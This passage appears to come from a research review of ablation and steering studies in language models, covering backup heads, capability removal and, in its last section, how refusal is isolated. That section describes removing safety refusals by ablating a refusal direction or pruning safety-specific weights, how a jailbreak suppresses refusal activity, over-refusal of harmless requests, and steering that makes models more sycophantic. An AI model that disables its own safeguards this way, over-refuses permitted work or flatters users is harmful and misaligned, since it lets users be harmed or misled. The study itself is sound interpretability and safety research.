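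A positive interaction means that removing both parts does less damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. This happens if A passes information to B and neither is useful alone. For example, if the intact model scores 90 per cent and removing A, B or both leaves 40 per cent, the interaction is $40 - 40 - 40 + 90 = +50$. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) tested 36 pairs of heads in the indirect-object circuit. In each pair, one head helps to locate the repeated name and the other directs attention away from it. All 36 pairs had positive interactions.

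Papers describe these results in conflicting ways. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) ablated attention heads and MLP neurons in medical language models, separately and together. In AlphaMed-8B, the joint damage was about 24 per cent less than the sum of the separate damage, which the study interprets as redundancy. But backup components are also redundant, and they make the joint damage larger than the sum. A chain of dependent parts would also explain the AlphaMed result. That result comes from a single measurement that nobody has repeated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also use the opposite sign from the formula above. Publishing all four scores avoids the confusion.

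The size of an interaction can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose accuracy is 99 per cent in the intact model, 95 per cent when either part is removed alone and 80 per cent when both are removed. The interaction is −11 points, but converting the accuracies to log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, gives about +0.09, which is close to zero. The interaction of −55 points in the first example becomes −2.5 in log-odds, so it appears on both scales.

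### When there are too many combinations

A model with $n$ components has $2^n$ possible sets to remove. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, which is few enough to test, but about $2 \times 10^{43}$ sets in all. Testing only pairs isn't enough, because if any one of three components can do a job, removing two of them changes nothing. Researchers therefore use several substitutes for a full search.

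Group ablation removes all the components that seem to have the same role. Wang and colleagues discovered the backups this way, and there is some evidence that grouping by role is sensible. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) tested all 45 pairs among ten heads in the same circuit. Pairs of name movers and pairs of attention-directing heads were mostly redundant, while the strongest cooperation was between heads with different roles.

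However, a head that behaves like another won't necessarily compensate for it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backups that most resemble name movers had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. The effect of head 10.2, whose role in the intact model is less obvious, rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were absent. The researchers replaced activations with those from one other prompt rather than with an average, which may account for some of the difference from earlier results.

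Conditional search starts with a known set of important components. The experimenter measures the effect of ablating each remaining component, then ablates the known set and measures each effect again with that set still ablated. The components whose effects grow most are the most likely backups. The number of measurements grows only in proportion to the number of candidates. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based on each component's behaviour in the intact model can always distinguish a completely inactive backup from an irrelevant component.

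Their method ranked a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. As a control, they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, and the figure fell to 40 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. The evidence from other circuits is weaker. Across twelve further tests, the rank correlation between their score and the measured repair averaged 0.12, although the correlation was positive in eleven of them.

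A greedy version of this search adds the strongest candidate to the removed set and repeats. It can still fail if two backups remain and either is sufficient, because removing just one has no effect.

Shapley values give each component a share of the total performance. They come from game theory, where they divide a reward among players who earned it together. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) applies them to attention heads by imagining that all the heads start switched off and then come on one at a time. A head's value is the average improvement when it comes on, over every possible order:

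$$\varphi_h = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{\pi \in P}\big[V(A_\pi \cup \{h\}) - V(A_\pi)\big].$$

Here $P$ is the set of orders, $A_\pi$ is the set of heads already on when $h$ comes on in order $\pi$, and $V$ is performance minus performance with every head off.

In the biology example, adding A first raises accuracy from 30 to 87 per cent, and adding it second raises it from 88 to 90. A's Shapley value is the average of these gains, 57 and 2, or 29.5 points. B's is 30.5, and together they add up to the full 60-point gain. These values correct the impression that neither part matters, but they hide the interaction, because two independent parts that added 29.5 and 30.5 points would have the same Shapley values.

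Calculating Shapley values exactly requires every combination of components, so studies such as *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) approximate them. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) points out that a component may contribute even if removing it has no effect. A Shapley value of zero doesn't prove that a component has no effect either, because help in some combinations and harm in others can cancel out.

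Researchers can also test a proposed circuit by ablating everything else. In this test, the 26-head circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's normal logit difference. But if a model has two identical routes to an answer, a circuit containing only one of them would pass, and the test would not reveal the other. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) generalises this point to all either-or structures, since a circuit needs only one branch of each to reproduce the model's normal performance.

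Wang and colleagues therefore added a stricter requirement, that the circuit and the whole model perform about equally well when any set of the circuit's heads is removed from both. A simpler circuit without the backup heads came closer to the model's normal performance than the full circuit did, but it failed this requirement when they removed random sets of heads or all the heads with one role. The full circuit did well on those tests. But a greedy search found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by as much as 87 per cent of the original logit difference, so even this unusually well-studied circuit is incomplete.

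### Which part causes the behaviour?

When the interaction is close to zero, each part has about the same effect whether or not the other is present, so each part's contribution can be stated separately. In the biology example, only 5 of the 60 lost points can be attributed to A or B individually. The other 55 are lost only when both are removed, and no measurement can divide them between the two parts without a convention such as the Shapley value.

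Philosophers distinguish two situations in which this happens. In the first, preemption, one cause produces the effect and thereby prevents a backup from doing so. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) treats backup heads as a case of preemption. The name movers do most of the copying in the intact model, and the backups do it after the name movers are removed, so the question has a reasonable answer once we specify which model we mean. Someone monitoring a behaviour needs to know which components are active in normal use, but someone removing a capability also needs to find the backups.

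In overdetermination, two causes act at once and either would have been enough to produce the behaviour. Neither is necessary, and nothing in the intact model makes one of them the real cause. There is therefore no single answer to which part is responsible, although the behaviour does require at least one of the two.

A component's effect can even change direction when other components are ablated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 118 heads outside the indirect-object circuit. With the circuit intact, this lowered the logit difference by 1.44, so those heads were helping the model choose the right name. When the circuit had already been ablated, removing the same heads raised the logit difference by 1.08, so they had been pushing the model towards the wrong name.

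## Removing one capability and checking the others

The indirect-object task is narrow enough to trace to particular heads, but arithmetic, translation and common sense are much broader. Several teams have tried to remove one such ability from a trained model and then measured what else changed. They chose what to remove in very different ways, and something besides the target usually changed too.

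### Training an edit to remove one ability

Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, did not search for existing components to ablate. They trained a small change to the weights that would make the model fail at one task, and penalised the change for affecting anything else. The change takes the form of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap way to fine-tune a model. Each weight matrix $W$ becomes

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA,$$

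where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices that training adjusts, $\alpha$ is a fixed scale and $r$ is the rank. With the rank of 2 that Fu and colleagues used, the change to each matrix is a sum of just two rank-one pieces.

The training data for a task pairs each prompt $x$ with a right answer $y^+$ and a wrong one $y^-$. For "Translate 'cat' to French", these are "chat" and "chien". Training lowers the quantity

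$$\log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x),$$

which is the model's preference for the right answer. Another term penalises the edit for producing any output on ordinary text, and two more keep it small and concentrated in few weights.

Fu and colleagues repeated this for 24 tasks in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters. The table shows some of the results. Perplexity measures prediction error on ordinary text. A perplexity of 11 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens. The general score is the model's average accuracy on new questions, about 50 from each of the 24 tasks.

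| Ability targeted | Accuracy before and after | Perplexity (11.12 before) | General score (0.497 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical computation | 100% → 0% | 11.11 | 0.516 |
| Moral reasoning | 94.4% → 19.4% | 11.21 | 0.480 |
| Common sense | 94.9% → 56.4% | 12.42 | 0.379 |
| Dialogue | 82.5% → 0% | 13.56 | 0.413 |
| Reading comprehension | 62.1% → 24.1% | 17.18 | 0.426 |
| Language generation | 100% → 77.8% | 50.60 | 0.415 |
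| Spatial reasoning | 72.5% → 75.0% | 11.04 | 0.519 |
| Average of all 24 | 67.5% → 41.6% | 13.90 | 0.472 |

Mathematical computation was the cleanest case, because the edit removed the capability with no measured collateral damage. Language generation was the hardest. The model kept most of its accuracy on the target, but its perplexity more than quadrupled. Fu and colleagues suggest that abilities involving a lot of text generation are harder to isolate because they depend on broad, shared circuitry. That is plausible, but the experiment's design would produce a similar result anyway. The edit had to impair language generation without affecting the prediction of ordinary text, and for a language model these are nearly the same thing. Perplexity is therefore closer to a second measure of the target here than to a measure of collateral damage.

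Fu and colleagues define accuracy as the share of questions on which the model rates the right answer above the wrong one, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. The score of 0 for mathematics therefore suggests that the model can still tell the answers apart but now rates the wrong one higher. Their stated aim was to make both answers equally likely, but the quantity above keeps falling once the wrong answer becomes the more likely one. In their printed examples, the wrong answer overtook the right one on two indirect-object prompts. On one of them, the right name went from 31 percentage points ahead to 22 behind.

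Some of the tasks also measure something narrower than the capability they are named after. The moral-reasoning examples include "Is it right to help others?" and "Should you keep promises?", with "yes" as the right answer and "no" as the wrong one. An edit that only made the model favour "no" would lower the score on such questions without changing its moral reasoning. Each test set has only about 20 to 40 questions, so the apparent improvement in spatial reasoning may come from a single question.

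Fu and colleagues compared their trained edit with eight existing methods, using each method to pick the ten components most important for a task and corrupting those components with noise. On the indirect-object task, the method that compares average activations lowered accuracy by 18 points and raised perplexity to 210, while the trained edit lowered accuracy by 43 points and left perplexity at 11.2. This is good evidence that a trained edit does less unintended damage than noise. It is weaker evidence of where the ability was, because the edit, unlike the noise, was trained to spare ordinary text. Fu and colleagues also note that the two-dimensional change they found may not be the only one that works, or the smallest.

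### Removing weights that few inputs use

Training an edit to remove an ability requires examples of that ability. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) divided a model's weights without such examples, then examined which abilities depended on each part. They mainly targeted memorisation, in the strict sense of reciting training text word for word.

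Merullo and colleagues used the curvature of the loss, which describes how sharply the model's prediction error rises when the weights move in a given direction. Earlier work had found high curvature around individual memorised examples, since a slight change to the weights can spoil an exact recitation. Merullo and colleagues point out that the pattern reverses when curvature is averaged over many texts, because each memorised passage is sensitive to a different direction. For example, a direction with a curvature of 100 for one passage in a thousand and zero for the rest averages 0.1, while a direction with a curvature of 5 for every passage averages 5. Directions with low average curvature should therefore include most of those used for recitation, and directions with high average curvature should be those that many texts share.

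Computing the curvature for every pair of weights is impossible in a large model, so the researchers used an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix $W$ in the MLP layers they studied, they ran about 20 million tokens through the model and recorded the activations $a$ entering the matrix and the gradients $g$ at its output, which show how the loss would respond to a change there. They then found the eigenvectors $v_j$ of the average of $aa^\top$, with eigenvalues $\mu_j$, and the eigenvectors $u_i$ of the average of $gg^\top$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. The matrix can be written exactly as

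$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j,$$

and the curvature belonging to each piece is approximately $\lambda_i \mu_j$. A piece ranks high if inputs are often large along $v_j$ and the loss is sensitive to outputs along $u_i$. The edit keeps the highest-ranking pieces until they account for 60 per cent of the total curvature, and sets the other coefficients to zero.

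Merullo and colleagues applied this edit to three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose training data is public. They tested the edit on passages that the model could originally continue exactly for 48 tokens. The model's success rate on these passages fell from 99.9 to 3.4 per cent, and on a separate set of famous quotations from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent. Perplexity rose from 19.04 to 22.84. Another method, which was trained on memorised passages, did almost as well on similar passages, but after it the model could still recite 60 per cent of the quotations.

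Curvature may not be essential to this result. A simpler edit, which drops the components of each matrix with the smallest singular values and uses no data to rank them, reduced the two figures to 3.0 and 17.5 per cent with slightly lower perplexity. The curvature method had a clearer advantage in removing quotations from a smaller model, where 27.7 per cent remained, compared with 39.6 per cent after the simpler edit.

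The best evidence that such an edit can remove memorised data without removing general skill comes from an experiment with an image classifier. The researchers knew exactly what the model had memorised because they had trained it with random labels on a tenth of its images. The curvature edit reduced the share of those images given the memorised wrong label from 81.6 to 3.5 per cent, and raised the share given the true label from 10.5 to 66.5 per cent. The model's accuracy on new images also rose.

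In the language model, abilities other than recitation were affected to very different degrees.

| Kind of task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The damage to mathematics was quite specific. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model repeated the original model's steps word for word, but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220. On a set of hard exam questions, its mathematics score fell from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent, while its computer-science score stayed at about 26. Factual recall declined most for rarer kinds of facts. Accuracy in naming companies' chief executives fell by 78 per cent, while accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed.

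One explanation is that the model had memorised many sums. Another is that exact calculation relies on a delicate mechanism that the model uses for few other texts, which would also have low average curvature. Merullo and colleagues leave this open, but they did find that tasks whose activations lay more along the low-curvature directions lost more accuracy when the edit removed those directions. They don't claim to have erased the memories completely, and expect that further training could bring some back.

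### Borrowing a contrast from brain imaging

Neuroscientists locate a person's language areas by comparing brain activity while the person reads sentences with activity while they read made-up words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied the same test to language models. They showed each model 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words, and recorded every coordinate of the residual stream after every layer. Each coordinate at each layer counts as one unit, so an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 131,072 units. They ranked the units by a $t$-statistic, which divides the difference between a unit's two average responses by the uncertainty in that difference, and called the top-ranked units the model's language network.

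Zeroing the top 1 per cent of units destroyed the models' ability to write. Given "The quick brown fox", one model repeated "fool" over and over, but with the same number of random units zeroed instead, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". Across ten models and three sets of language tests, zeroing even the top 0.125 per cent had an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units.

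Removing the units has a large effect, but it doesn't separate language from other abilities. The human patients who inspired the comparison can lose much of their language and still do arithmetic or reason about other people's beliefs. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't show this separation, because a model that can't understand a sentence can't attempt any task posed in words. The units respond more to ordinary language than to equations or computer code, but that difference in activity doesn't show what the model can do without them.

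Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle offer another explanation of the damage in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025). In most models, a few units have activations up to 20 times as large as others in their layer, and just rounding these values can ruin performance. If the language network includes some of these units, zeroing it would ruin performance whatever they do for language. The $t$-statistic gives some protection because multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 doesn't change it, so units aren't selected for size alone. But a handful of very large units could still be in the set by chance or because they do respond to sentences. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared their units with only three random sets per model. Random units with similarly large activations, set to their mean instead of zero, would be a much stronger control.

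The same method worked less well for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for units for demanding reasoning by contrasting hard sums with easy ones. They looked for units for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe, by contrasting stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Ablating the selected units had the expected specific effect in three of ten models for reasoning and four of ten for theory of mind.

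*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) followed this up with 16 models of up to 90 billion parameters, and the specific effects mostly disappeared. Removing the selected units did no significantly greater damage than removing random ones. On a mathematics test, removing the units that responded least did the most harm. On all three tests of theory of mind, removing the units chosen with sums did more damage than removing those chosen with stories about beliefs. The new study had the models write out their answers, whereas the earlier one compared the probabilities of the options, which may explain part of the difference in results. The theory-of-mind contrast also uses only ten stories of each kind.

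Comparing two languages is fairer, because a model that fails in one can still show what it can do in the other. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, a 2026 audit of 17 models, ablated the neurons that mattered most for Chinese and, separately, those that mattered most for English. Ablating the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but ablating the English neurons hurt English more than Chinese in only five, so only those five showed a double dissociation.

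The audit also added the two differences, and the sum was positive in all 17 models. If Chinese were simply the more fragile language, and the two ablations were equally severe, the differences would cancel. A positive sum is some evidence of language-specific parts, though it could also arise if the Chinese ablation did more damage overall. The detailed results changed with the method used to score each neuron's importance. The only conclusion that held in every check was that most models have some structure specific to a language.

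Hanna and colleagues looked for a shared language mechanism by comparing the circuits for ten tasks in five models. Five tasks concerned the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five concerned its use, such as recalling capital cities. Two circuits for form typically shared 15 per cent of their combined connections, hardly more than the 11 per cent shared by a circuit for form and one for use. Yet a circuit for one form task performed other form tasks better than it performed use tasks. The mechanisms for form and use therefore look more separate when we compare what the circuits can do than when we compare their connections.

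### Moving one concept and measuring the others

All these experiments began with a target and checked a few other abilities afterwards. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead gave four concepts equal attention. They generated sentences from a grammar that set each sentence's voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They then trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

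Their first tests concerned what the features represent. Let $R_{ij}$ be the importance of feature $i$ for predicting concept $j$, expressed as a share. Two scores summarise the table of shares:

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_j R_{ij}\log R_{ij}, \qquad C_j = 1 + \sum_i R_{ij}\log R_{ij}.$$

The disentanglement score is near 1 if feature $i$ helps to predict only one concept and near 0 if it helps equally with all of them. The completeness score is near 1 if only one feature helps to predict concept $j$ and low if many features do. Disentanglement was high because most features were each about one concept, but completeness was low because it generally took about ten features to predict a concept as well as possible.

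From these scores, Mueller and colleagues expected that changing a feature would not affect other concepts, and might not affect its own either, because about nine other features also represent it. To test this, they took the feature most correlated with each concept, set it to five times its highest normal value, and used classifiers on the model's last layer to see which concepts changed. The features affected their own concepts, but also many unrelated ones.

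The researchers measured this with a selectivity score, the size of the change in the target divided by the total size of the changes in all the other concepts. The average was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model and the autoencoder. At 0.25, the unintended changes add up to four times the intended one. If they were spread evenly over eight other values, each would be half as large as the change in the target. A few features scored much better than average, with the best at 1.29, so some concepts can be changed fairly selectively. Making two concepts occur together more often in the autoencoder's training data did little to change the pattern.

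Mueller and colleagues found almost no interaction between features, so interactions do not explain why steering one feature also changed other concepts. When they steered two features at once, the result was nearly the exact sum of the separate effects, with $R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00. Suppose a tense feature raises the past-tense reading by 3 and the positive-sentiment reading by 1, and a sentiment feature raises positive sentiment by 4. Steering both raises positive sentiment by 5, so the effects are perfectly additive even though the tense feature changes sentiment. The two-by-two design for ablations has the same limit, since two parts with zero interaction may each still affect several abilities.

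Testing one concept at a time can't detect side effects on other concepts. With four concepts there are four intended effects and twelve possible side effects, and a study that steers tense and then checks only tense measures only the intended effect. Every autoencoder in the experiment looked successful on that kind of test. High disentanglement doesn't rule out side effects either, because it describes when a feature is active, while side effects depend on what later layers do with the vector the feature adds. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov had earlier found that the features that best detect a concept in the input are mostly not the ones that control it in the output.

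These results come from steering, and forcing a feature to five times its maximum is a more drastic change than removing it. If later layers respond linearly to the activations, a smaller change would reduce the intended and unintended effects proportionally and leave the selectivity score unchanged, but this isn't guaranteed. The sentences were also artificial, and the classifiers measured the model's internal state rather than the text it would have written.

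### Model size and the choice of other tests

Most of this evidence comes from models with between 70 million and 13 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues repeated their removal of common sense in six models of up to 9 billion parameters, and accuracy fell in all of them, by between 10 and 38 points. A larger model has more neurons to divide among its abilities, which might make one ability easier to remove without damaging the others. It may also have more ways to do the same task, which would make removal less complete. Jamaa and colleagues tested much larger models, but the method they examined did not reliably find specialised units at any size, so their results can't show whether size makes removal easier or harder.

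How selective a removal appears also depends heavily on which other abilities are tested. If Merullo and colleagues had tested only logic and answering questions from a supplied text, they could have reported that memorisation can be removed with almost no damage to other abilities. They found losses because they also tested arithmetic and unaided recall.

Averages can hide such losses even when a study has tested the right abilities. Fu and colleagues' questions could fill a table of 24 edits by 24 abilities, but they report only the average for each edit. If an edit cut one unrelated ability from 80 to 30 per cent and left the others alone, the average would fall by about 2 points. The average fall across their edits was 2.5 points, which could mean slight damage everywhere or the near-total loss of one neighbouring ability. The full table would distinguish these cases. It should include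 the abilities most likely to share parts with the target, such as counting and dates when the target is arithmetic.

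## Separating refusal from other behaviour

Researchers have tried harder to isolate refusal than any other safety property. Nearly every chat model refuses some requests, and refusals are easy to recognise in text. In the usual experiment, researchers weaken or strengthen refusal and check what else changes. The results have become harder to interpret as these checks have become more thorough.

### One direction that controls refusal

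Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. In each model, they compared average activations on harmful and harmless requests and found a single direction in the residual stream. Ablating this direction made the model refuse far fewer harmful requests, while adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can strain the body.

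Using a direction both to cause and to stop refusals gives better evidence than ablation alone. General damage might stop a model from refusing, but it is unlikely to make the model warn people about yoga. Arditi and colleagues also measured activity along the direction without changing it. In a small Qwen model, a jailbreak (text written to get around refusals) reduced this activity to about the level seen on harmless requests, while random text of the same length left it high. They tested only one model and one jailbreak.

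Most general abilities survived the ablation. In the largest model from each of five families, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics changed by between −1.4 and +1.5 points. TruthfulQA scores, however, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. Ren and colleagues found that TruthfulQA scores usually track general ability across models, so a fall in TruthfulQA alone suggests something more specific than general damage.

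The side effects are small partly because the researchers compared many candidate directions and looked for one that controlled refusal while changing other behaviour as little as possible. A typical direction that affects refusal may have larger side effects.

The ablation removed the direction throughout the model, so any remaining refusals must have come from something else. Some models still refused many requests. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model is normally given written safety instructions from its developer at the start of each conversation. After the ablation, it gave harmful answers to 79.9 per cent of the harmful test requests when those instructions were left out, but to only 22.6 per cent when they were included. The instructions made little difference to the Qwen models.

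Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for its effect, and they accept that it might represent harm or danger instead. Zhao and colleagues later separated harmfulness from refusal, which shows that this doubt was reasonable.

### Weights that matter for safety and for everything else

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), Wei, Huang and colleagues searched the weights of two Llama 2 chat models for the parts responsible for refusal. They scored each weight's importance for refusing harmful requests and, separately, for following ordinary instructions.

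Removing the weights most important for refusal stopped the smaller model from refusing, but it also lowered average accuracy on six general tests from 0.58 to about 0.35. Guessing would score about 0.375, because three of the tests offer two options per question and three offer four. The model had apparently lost all the abilities that the tests measure. The scoring program counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a failure to refuse, so the refusal score could not distinguish nonsense from a real answer.

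Wei and colleagues therefore excluded the shared weights. If weights 1 to 5 matter most for refusing and weights 3 to 8 matter most for ordinary instructions, only weights 1 and 2 count as specific to safety. Removing these specific weights, less than 3 per cent of the total, stopped nearly all refusals and kept accuracy above 0.5. That could still be a considerable loss, since a fall from 0.58 to 0.5 would remove about two-fifths of the model's advantage over guessing. A related method, which removed rank-one pieces of the weight matrices, kept accuracy at 0.58, and the model stopped refusing 71 per cent of harmful requests in ordinary use.

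The subtraction identifies weights as safety-specific only relative to the researchers' sample of ordinary instructions. A weight that the model needs for Hindi, for example, would be labelled safety-specific if the sample contained no Hindi. The result shows that a small set of weights can be necessary for refusal and matter little for six common tests, but not that those weights carry out the refusal alone. The model presumably still needs the shared weights to understand the request and write a reply.

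Wei and colleagues also found that information about harm is spread across much more of the model than refusal depends on. More than half of the attention heads distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95 per cent accuracy. Yet removing the most accurate heads separated safety from general ability less well than removing the safety-specific weights did, so a head can carry information about harm that the model doesn't need in order to refuse.

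### Several kinds of refusal

Models also decline harmless requests, saying for example that a question is too vague, that they have no body, or that they have never heard of the person mentioned. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for harmful and inappropriate requests were more similar to each other than to those for vague or impossible requests.

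Despite these differences, adding almost any of the directions made the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. Joad and colleagues assembled 200 prompts on which the unaltered model refused half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. When they steered Gemma 2 along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, it refused every harmful request and 97 per cent of the harmless ones, so it was no better at telling them apart. They compare the directions to a single control knob. The direction for incomplete requests was one exception, as it left Qwen's refusal rates almost unchanged.

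These figures come from strong steering, and any two interventions that make a model refuse nearly everything will look alike. Joad and colleagues report a similar trade-off at lower strengths, although the refusal rate rose more gradually for some categories unrelated to safety. The directions differed more clearly in the wording of the responses. Steering along the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while other directions produced legal disclaimers or moral judgments. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, a 2026 analysis of Gemma 2, likewise separates the refusal direction into components for different categories and finds directions that affect the vocabulary of refusals.

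A sparse autoencoder helped to explain the pattern. A small core of features was active in many kinds of refusal, while a larger number were active in only one or a few. Adding a direction built from any one category's features again raised refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Random sets of features had much weaker effects.

When Joad and colleagues ablated the direction for harmful requests, safety refusals fell sharply, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of vague requests, impossible requests and requests that treat the model as a person. An experimenter who tested only harmful requests would have wrongly concluded that the model could no longer refuse.

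A second test, on a different pool of prompts, complicates this result. Ablating the main safety direction turned only 2 to 14 per cent of refusals into answers, depending on the model, while ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories turned 70 to 87 per cent into answers. The weak effect of the safety direction here is hard to reconcile with the collapse in the first test, so the choice of prompts evidently matters a great deal. The second test also supports part of the older account, because one direction can still control most refusals if it reflects many kinds of them.

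Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared two kinds of refusal in a more controlled way. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. One set might ask for the phone number of a fictional person, which the model cannot know, and of a real private person, which it should not reveal. Each of these prompts would be paired with a similar question that the model should answer. Subtracting the activations for each answerable prompt from those for its counterpart gave one direction for lack of knowledge and one for safety.

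At the layer where these two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in six models. For two directions of length 1 with cosine $c$, the part of each that lies along the line midway between them, and the part left over, have lengths

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}} \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}} .$$

With $c = 0.75$, the shared part is 0.94 times as long as the whole direction. The two kinds of refusal therefore have a great deal in common, but the part specific to each is still 0.35 times as long as the whole direction.

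Son and colleagues measured activations just before the model began its answer, and used only prompts that all six models handled as intended. The two directions may therefore share little more than preparation to refuse. The design could also explain why they were more similar than most pairs in Joad and colleagues' study, where the categories differed in subject as well as in the reason for refusing.

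The overlap was also uneven. A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80 to 86 per cent accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58 to 63 per cent accuracy, where guessing would score 50. Researchers looking for a general refusal signal could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which kind of refusal they start with.

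Mistaken refusals of harmless requests may also work differently from refusals of harmful ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeated the ablation of a single direction and reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68 to 20 per cent. But the activations for harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused lay among those for requests it had answered. The direction that separates refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones therefore does not distinguish wrongly refused requests from answered ones.

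### Safety and the language of the answer

Refusal also has to work in every language a model can use. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, asked whether the parts of a model involved in safety can be changed without affecting the language of the answer. They used sparse autoencoders on three models and eight languages. For each language, they found the features that best predicted a harmful answer, those that best predicted a harmless one, and those that best identified the language.

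They then compared the vectors that these features add to the residual stream. They took each safety feature's highest cosine similarity with any of the language features and averaged the results. In the late layers, where the safety features were most informative, the average for features that predict harmful answers was about 0.30 in Llama, 0.34 in Qwen and only 0.1 in Gemma. Even where the vectors were similar, the features were often different, so counting shared features would have missed much of the overlap.

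To test whether the overlap matters, Upadhyaya and Sikdar ablated the features that predicted harmful answers in Hindi. This made all three models safer, but the drawbacks differed between models.

| Model | Overlap with Hindi features | Answers that remained fully fluent | Effect on use of Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.518 | 76.1% | Fell substantially |
| Qwen | 0.541 | 79.3% | Fell substantially |
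| Gemma | 0.041 | 95.4% | Little change |

The difference between Gemma and the other two models fits the prediction that more overlap means less fluency after ablation. The comparison between Llama and Qwen fits less well, since Qwen had slightly more overlap than Llama but was slightly more fluent.

Upadhyaya and Sikdar found a wider range of overlap in an experiment that altered the safety features for Vietnamese and substituted features for Chinese. The similarity between the two sets was 0.03 in Llama, 0.22 in Gemma and 0.81 in Qwen. The share of text in Vietnamese fell by 0.4, 5.1 and 61.3 percentage points respectively. When they avoided the overlap by using only safety features orthogonal to the language features, the answers stayed in Vietnamese, but harmful answers fell by 12.4 per cent instead of 20.4.

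These results support the prediction, but three models per experiment are too few to establish how accurate it is. The autoencoders came from different sources, which may account for some of the difference between Gemma and the other models. The intervention also replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's inexact reconstruction, which may have damaged fluency. Running each model on the reconstruction without ablating any features would show how much damage the reconstruction causes.

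### Spillover between safety behaviours

Exam scores and fluency are fairly distant from refusal. Other safety behaviours are closer, and Siu and colleagues measured them systematically. They applied five steering methods to three models, with the aim of making each model more willing to answer harmful requests, less prone to invent facts, or less biased. They then tested it on 17 datasets. Their entanglement score is the typical size of the change outside the target,

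$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{d \in P}\big(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\big)^2},$$

where $P$ is the set of datasets that measure something other than the target and $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$. Like the averages in Fu and colleagues' study, it can hide a large change on a single dataset.

Reasoning changed by less than 2 per cent on this measure, whatever the target. The largest changes were in social behaviours, such as flattering the user or prolonging the conversation, and in moral and political judgments. Models steered to answer harmful requests became more sycophantic and tried harder to keep the user talking. The effect on everyday moral judgment was severe in Llama and negligible in Qwen. In both Llama and Qwen, one method of suppressing refusals also made the model less likely to distort an opinion when rephrasing it.

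Interventions aimed at other behaviours also affected refusal. One attempt to make Llama contradict its source material less often left it partly willing to answer harmful requests. Steering against such errors also moved political views to the left in Gemma and to the right in Llama. A fixed connection between the two behaviours should have moved both models in the same direction, so the side effects seem to depend on the particular vector and model.

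Siu and colleagues normally rejected candidate vectors that greatly changed the model's answers to ordinary prompts, as Arditi and colleagues had done. Without that filter, entanglement rose sharply in most cases and often more than doubled. Applying the vector only to prompts that seemed relevant to the target suppressed refusals equally well and reduced the side effects, but did not eliminate them.

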